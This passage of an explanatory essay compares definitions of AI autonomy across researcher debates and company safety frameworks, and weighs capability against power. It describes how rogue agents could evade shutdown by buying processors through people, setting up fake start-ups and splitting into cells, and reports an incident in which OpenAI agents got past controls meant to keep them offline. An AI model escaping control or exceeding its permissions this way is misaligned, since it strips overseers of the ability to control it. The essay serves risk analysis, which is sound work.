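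Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, disagreed. He argued that a self-maintaining agent would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to shut it down. To remain important, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies' models, with far less computing power. If it grew rich enough to compete, it would attract police attention. Ngo was much more worried about misalignment in the millions of other AI systems that people would deliberately give sensitive work, including AI research.

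Ngo said that ARA began mainly as a benchmark, something that roughly tracks other dangers but is easier to measure, and that people later mistook it for a threat model. The 2023 pilot by Kinniment and colleagues only partly fits this account. They designed the tasks to rule out ARA, but they also wrote that systems capable of it could have wide-reaching consequences.

Ryan Greenblatt accepted that ARA was not a very compelling threat by itself but thought it was more useful as a threshold. He argued that a model that cannot buy computing power and keep itself running probably can't do most of the things that would make it directly dangerous, so ruling out ARA also "somewhat" bounds those dangers. He also thought that once a model is capable of ARA, even a moderate ability to improve itself would make the situation look frightening.

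Ngo agreed that failing at autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) rules out most danger, but thought this was because the bar is low. Ngo argued that most people could carry out tasks such as buying computing power, whereas the more plausible threats require expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt replied that surviving alone would take the skills of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded the point. They still disagreed about how much people should worry when a model reaches this bar.

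Greenblatt was mainly defending ARA as a test that can rule out danger, and Ngo was mainly denying that a model is dangerous just because it passes, so both can be right.

Even if they all agreed to call ARA a yardstick, Segerie and Ngo would still disagree about facts, such as how hard such agents would be to remove. Ngo thought that the more labour the agents had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. Hjalmar Wijk of METR replied that completely shutting down roughly human-level rogue agents could be difficult even with a concerted global effort. The agents could pay people to buy processors in shops, set up fake start-ups, and split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security. Wijk did not claim that they would control even 5% of the world's processors or that they could take over.

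Another factual question is whether AI companies will slow down. If they keep improving their models at full speed, a small population of fugitive agents will probably fall behind. But Greenblatt worried that in a world trying to pause dangerous AI research, agents that ignored the pause could catch up. He guessed that powerful rogue agents might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo thought that a world able to coordinate a pause could also deprive the agents of computing power. No test of a single model can settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what governments and companies do.

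### What AI companies count as dangerous autonomy

Companies also had to choose what to measure when they wrote their safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic based its early-warning line on a 50% success rate across replication tasks. In October 2024 it replaced the replication threshold with thresholds for AI research, including the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It kept a lower checkpoint for agents that could complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

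OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when a new version of its safety framework replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement". The new version moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research, so neither had its own thresholds anymore.

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version replaced this with levels for speeding up or automating AI research. It also added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade monitoring well enough to undermine human control.

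The table compares these definitions with those of Microsoft and the European Union. Some of them cover several of the four senses of autonomy.

| Framework | What it looks for | Closest sense of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Success on replication tasks | Self-maintenance |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Unaided task completion, in one field |
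| OpenAI, until April 2025 | Self-copying, self-improvement and acquiring resources | Mostly self-maintenance |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Large gains in researchers' output, or AI that improves itself | Unaided task completion, in one field |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Acquiring resources to run more copies | Self-maintenance |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automating AI research; evading oversight | Unaided task completion, and the ability to escape oversight |
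| Microsoft, 2025 ("advanced autonomy") | Completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research | Unaided task completion |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 ("loss of control") | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Freedom from oversight that nobody granted |

Unlike the company thresholds, the EU code describes an outcome, the loss of human control over a model. It lists deception, self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources, but a model could have one of these without people losing control of it. A company might therefore find that a model can replicate itself and still conclude, under the code, that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

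These definitions would classify the same agents differently. An agent that does excellent AI research but can't keep a bank account open would cross a research threshold and fail a replication test. A mediocre agent that earns just enough to rent a cheap server would pass the replication test without reaching the research threshold. A reader could not compare two companies' reports of "low autonomy risk" without checking which of these abilities each company had tested for.

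Moving to research thresholds means watching for something closer to the harm that worries Ngo, because research automation would happen inside companies that have plenty of computing power. But Greenblatt's argument for a lower bar still applies, because a company that watches only for the automation of whole research teams may get less warning than one that also watches for simpler abilities. Companies could all adopt the same definition of autonomy and still disagree about how much warning they need.

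### One model, two verdicts

By 2026 Anthropic had divided autonomy into two threat models. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of its policy, the first concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for goal-directed work and subterfuge. Such a system could act in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. The second concerns systems that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI.

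Only the research threat model is mainly about how much work a system can do. The first threat model requires only moderate ability and depends on what people have given the system access to. An agent could start to fall under it because an administrator gave it new passwords, even if the model itself had not changed.

Anthropic had already begun to define this risk by its consequences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model able to work alone for days could still fit that conclusion if its actions were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

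In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided that the threat model about access and subterfuge applied, though it judged the resulting risk to be very low. It decided that the other threat model, about research, did not apply, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier AI model.

The second answer depended on what Anthropic meant by automating research. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the company's suite, so it would have crossed a threshold defined by success on those tasks. Anthropic instead asks whether a model could replace an entire set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. In a survey of 18 staff, only one thought that Mythos Preview could replace even an entry-level researcher. The model's weaknesses included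 managing ambiguous tasks and checking its own work.

Anthropic also separates productivity from progress. It estimated that the model made staff about four times as productive, but said this was well short of the gain needed to double the pace of AI progress. To see how both can be true, suppose an advance takes ten days, five for researchers' work and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers four times as fast, their part takes 1.25 days and the whole advance takes 6.25 days, so progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

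The cause of the acceleration matters too, because the threshold covers only acceleration that comes from automating research. Anthropic found that its models' capabilities had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, but attributed this to specific advances by human researchers. If people were responsible, even a 4.3-fold acceleration would not cross the threshold. A threshold defined by the speed of progress alone would have led to a different verdict from the same measurements.

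According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, adds that the company kept its rating for the research threat at "low" with noticeably less confidence, and raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR found in November that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, which shows how uncertain the research question had become.

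An agreed definition would remove only part of that uncertainty. Anthropic and an outside reviewer could both accept "twice as fast because of AI" as the definition and still have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. They could get better evidence by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without the newest model, although a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to slow half its teams.

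### Should capability and power be kept apart?

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the debate confuses capability with power. They define power as the ability to change the world, and think it depends heavily on the access and authority that people give a system. For example, a brilliant legal adviser cannot pass a law without a vote. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think policy should focus on preventing AI from gaining too much power, rather than on trying to stop it from becoming capable. They also expect organisations to make a system prove itself in low-stakes work before trusting it with anything important.

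On this view, little can be inferred about danger from a score for unaided task completion without a description of the deployment. The forecasting project's two groups, for example, nearly agreed about AI's future capability but disagreed widely about when it would gain power. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

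Several sceptics made arguments similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Blake told another participant that focusing on technical advances was a mistake because people would decide how to use and regulate AI. Others expected governments and companies to react once AI began to cause serious harm.

One reply is that a sufficiently capable agent might gain power without waiting for people to give it, by finding a password, exploiting a flaw in its sandbox or persuading an employee to help. This has already happened in the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to keep them offline. In such cases, capability partly determines how much access the agent gets. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still helps to explain what happened, because the agents had more power than their formal permissions allowed.

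The reply also has limits, because getting onto some servers is far from controlling a country, and OpenAI eventually detected its agents. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could say the incident supports their advice to limit access, monitor closely and plan for systems that misbehave. Their critics could accept that advice and still doubt it will be enough as agents improve.

If both sides used "capability" for what an agent can do and "power" for what it can affect in its actual situation, two factual questions would remain. One is how quickly people will give agents more access when it is profitable. The other is how often agents can obtain access nobody meant to give them. Investigators who disagree about how autonomous the agents are can still study the first question by recording the permissions companies grant over time, and the second by having agents try to break out of well-guarded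 test environments.
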